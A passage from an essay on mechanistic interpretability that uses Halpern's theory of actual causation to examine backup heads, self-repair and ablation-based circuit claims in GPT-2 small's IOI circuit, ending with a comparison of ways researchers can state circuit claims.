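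The test applies to the earlier example of a name mover *N* and a backup *K*, where *N* = *T*, *K* = *T*(1 − *N*) and *Y* = *N* + *K*. When *T* is 1, *N* is 1 and *K* is 0. Setting *N* to 0 leaves *Y* at 1, because *K* switches on. If we set *N* to 0 and hold *K* at its actual value of 0, *Y* falls to 0. So by this test *N* caused the answer and *K* did not.

Researchers already run this test when they freeze backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.28 if the backups can respond and by about 0.85 if the backups are frozen. The larger figure better measures what the name movers did on those prompts.

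Whether a component counts as a cause depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern points out that a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy. Similarly, if a researcher does not know about *K* and writes *Y* = *N* + *T*(1 − *N*), the model has no backup to hold fixed. *Y* then stays at 1 when *N* is set to 0, so the name mover no longer counts as a cause. The researcher therefore has to include the backup in the model to show that the name mover was a cause.

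In the forest fire example, Halpern's definition counts the lightning and the match together as a cause, and each of them as only part of a cause. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, adds degrees of responsibility. A voter's responsibility for a victory is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of other votes that would have to change before this vote became decisive. That is 1/6 for an 11–0 victory and 1 for a 6–5 victory. If either of two heads could produce an answer alone, each would have a responsibility of 1/2.

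The backup heads fit the story about Billy only loosely. Together they already contribute to the answer in the intact network, and three of them do not change when the name movers are removed, so they are better described as partial causes. Head 10.2 is closer to a preempted cause, because it does little until the name movers are removed.

Whether an explanation should mention backups also depends on what it explains. Halpern distinguishes claims about a particular event from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". An explanation of why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" on one prompt can leave out a backup head that did nothing. But a general explanation of how the model moves names should include the backup heads, since they sometimes copy names on ordinary text even without ablation.

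Mueller raises a related difficulty, that the first cause in a chain may make no difference to the final outcome. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The small network with *r* = 1 − *c* and *Y* = *c* + *r* has the same structure. *c* affects *r* and *r* affects *Y*, but changing *c* does not change *Y*. A circuit that keeps only components with an effect on the output would leave out *c*.

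Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item, but did not show how the model computes that feature's activation. Mueller repeated the analysis with this activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain from features for specific numbers, through features for number sequences, to features for increasing sequences. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some of these local links and reading each edge of a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

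### Whether rough effect sizes are enough

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a threat to circuit analysis than it seems. To find a circuit, a researcher only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Suppose three heads have effects of 1, 0.9 and 0.02. If later components repair 70% of the damage from ablating either of the first two heads, the measured effects of those two heads fall to 0.3 and 0.27, still far above 0.02.

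This is a good defence when repair is partial, as it usually is on ordinary text. In the IOI circuit, it works for S-inhibition head 8.6, which ranks first when researchers patch heads one at a time by noising. It works badly for the name movers. Head 9.6, for example, appears helpful when patched by denoising but harmful when patched by noising, and no importance threshold would correct that difference in sign.

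The defence fails for the backups. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked 141 heads by the size of their effects in the intact network, none of the eight known backups was in the top 20. MLP layers show the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the IOI task well after they ablated any single MLP layer other than the first, but could not do it after they ablated all of those layers together. Someone who tested the layers one at a time might conclude that they are unnecessary for the task.

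Rushing and Nanda acknowledge much of this. They note that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, and that uneven repair may put borderline components on the wrong side of the threshold. They also wonder whether a perfectly repaired component is irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then be systematic, and researchers would get a distorted picture of what models compute. This concern seems right for anyone who wants to generalize from circuits, but it matters less to someone who needs only a few places to intervene.

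### What a circuit researcher can claim

Circuit researchers can respond to these problems in several ways. The table shows how they would describe the name-moving part of the IOI circuit, or the whole circuit, under each response.

| Response | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Limit the claim to the intact network | On IOI prompts, the name movers copy the right name into the output. |
| Include the backups | Three name movers and eight backup heads can supply the name. |
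| State roles conditionally | Head 10.2 adds 0.05 when the name movers work and 0.31 when they are ablated. |
| Describe groups | Ablating all eleven heads lowers the logit difference by 1.30. |
| Report interactions | The circuit contributes 4.75, the other heads 1.44, and the interaction is −2.52. |

A circuit explanation loses little when its claim is limited, and it can still be useful. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model that discards repeated names should struggle when both names are repeated. Before the sentence in which John gives someone a bottle of milk, they inserted one that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on normal prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This prediction did not require any head to keep its role under ablation, because only the prompt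 changed. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that their analysis does not cover how the S-inhibition heads behave on them.

But much of the evidence for circuits comes from ablation, so a researcher who makes claims only about the intact network still has to explain why a result from a damaged network supports them. Attention patterns, direct effects and tests on the weights avoid part of this problem.

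Including backup heads in a circuit helps explain the ablations that revealed them, but ablating the backups too may make further heads compensate, so there is no clear point at which to stop adding heads. The IOI circuit includes eight backup heads, and the greedy search still found sets of nodes for which it was badly incomplete.

Conditional roles are more accurate, and they let a reader predict what happens in the states they cover. They are practical for a few important conditions, such as whether the name movers are working, or when a short rule like the affine law for counterweights covers many states.

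Describing heads as a group works well when they are redundant. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the separate effects of the eleven name-moving heads add up to 0.67, about half of their joint effect of 1.30. But a group's effect, like a single head's, can depend on the rest of the network. The joint effect of the circuit's 26 heads falls by more than half when the other heads are ablated.

Reporting interactions, the option Vaidyanathan and colleagues prefer, helps readers judge how far to trust the roles, although it does not make those roles any more stable. For a whole circuit, a researcher who reports faithfulness has already run the intact model and the isolated circuit, so the basic version needs only two more conditions, one with the circuit ablated and one with everything ablated. If the interaction is small, the circuit as a whole does about as much in the full network as it does alone.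 If it is as large as in the IOI circuit, the faithfulness score should not be the main evidence for the explanation.
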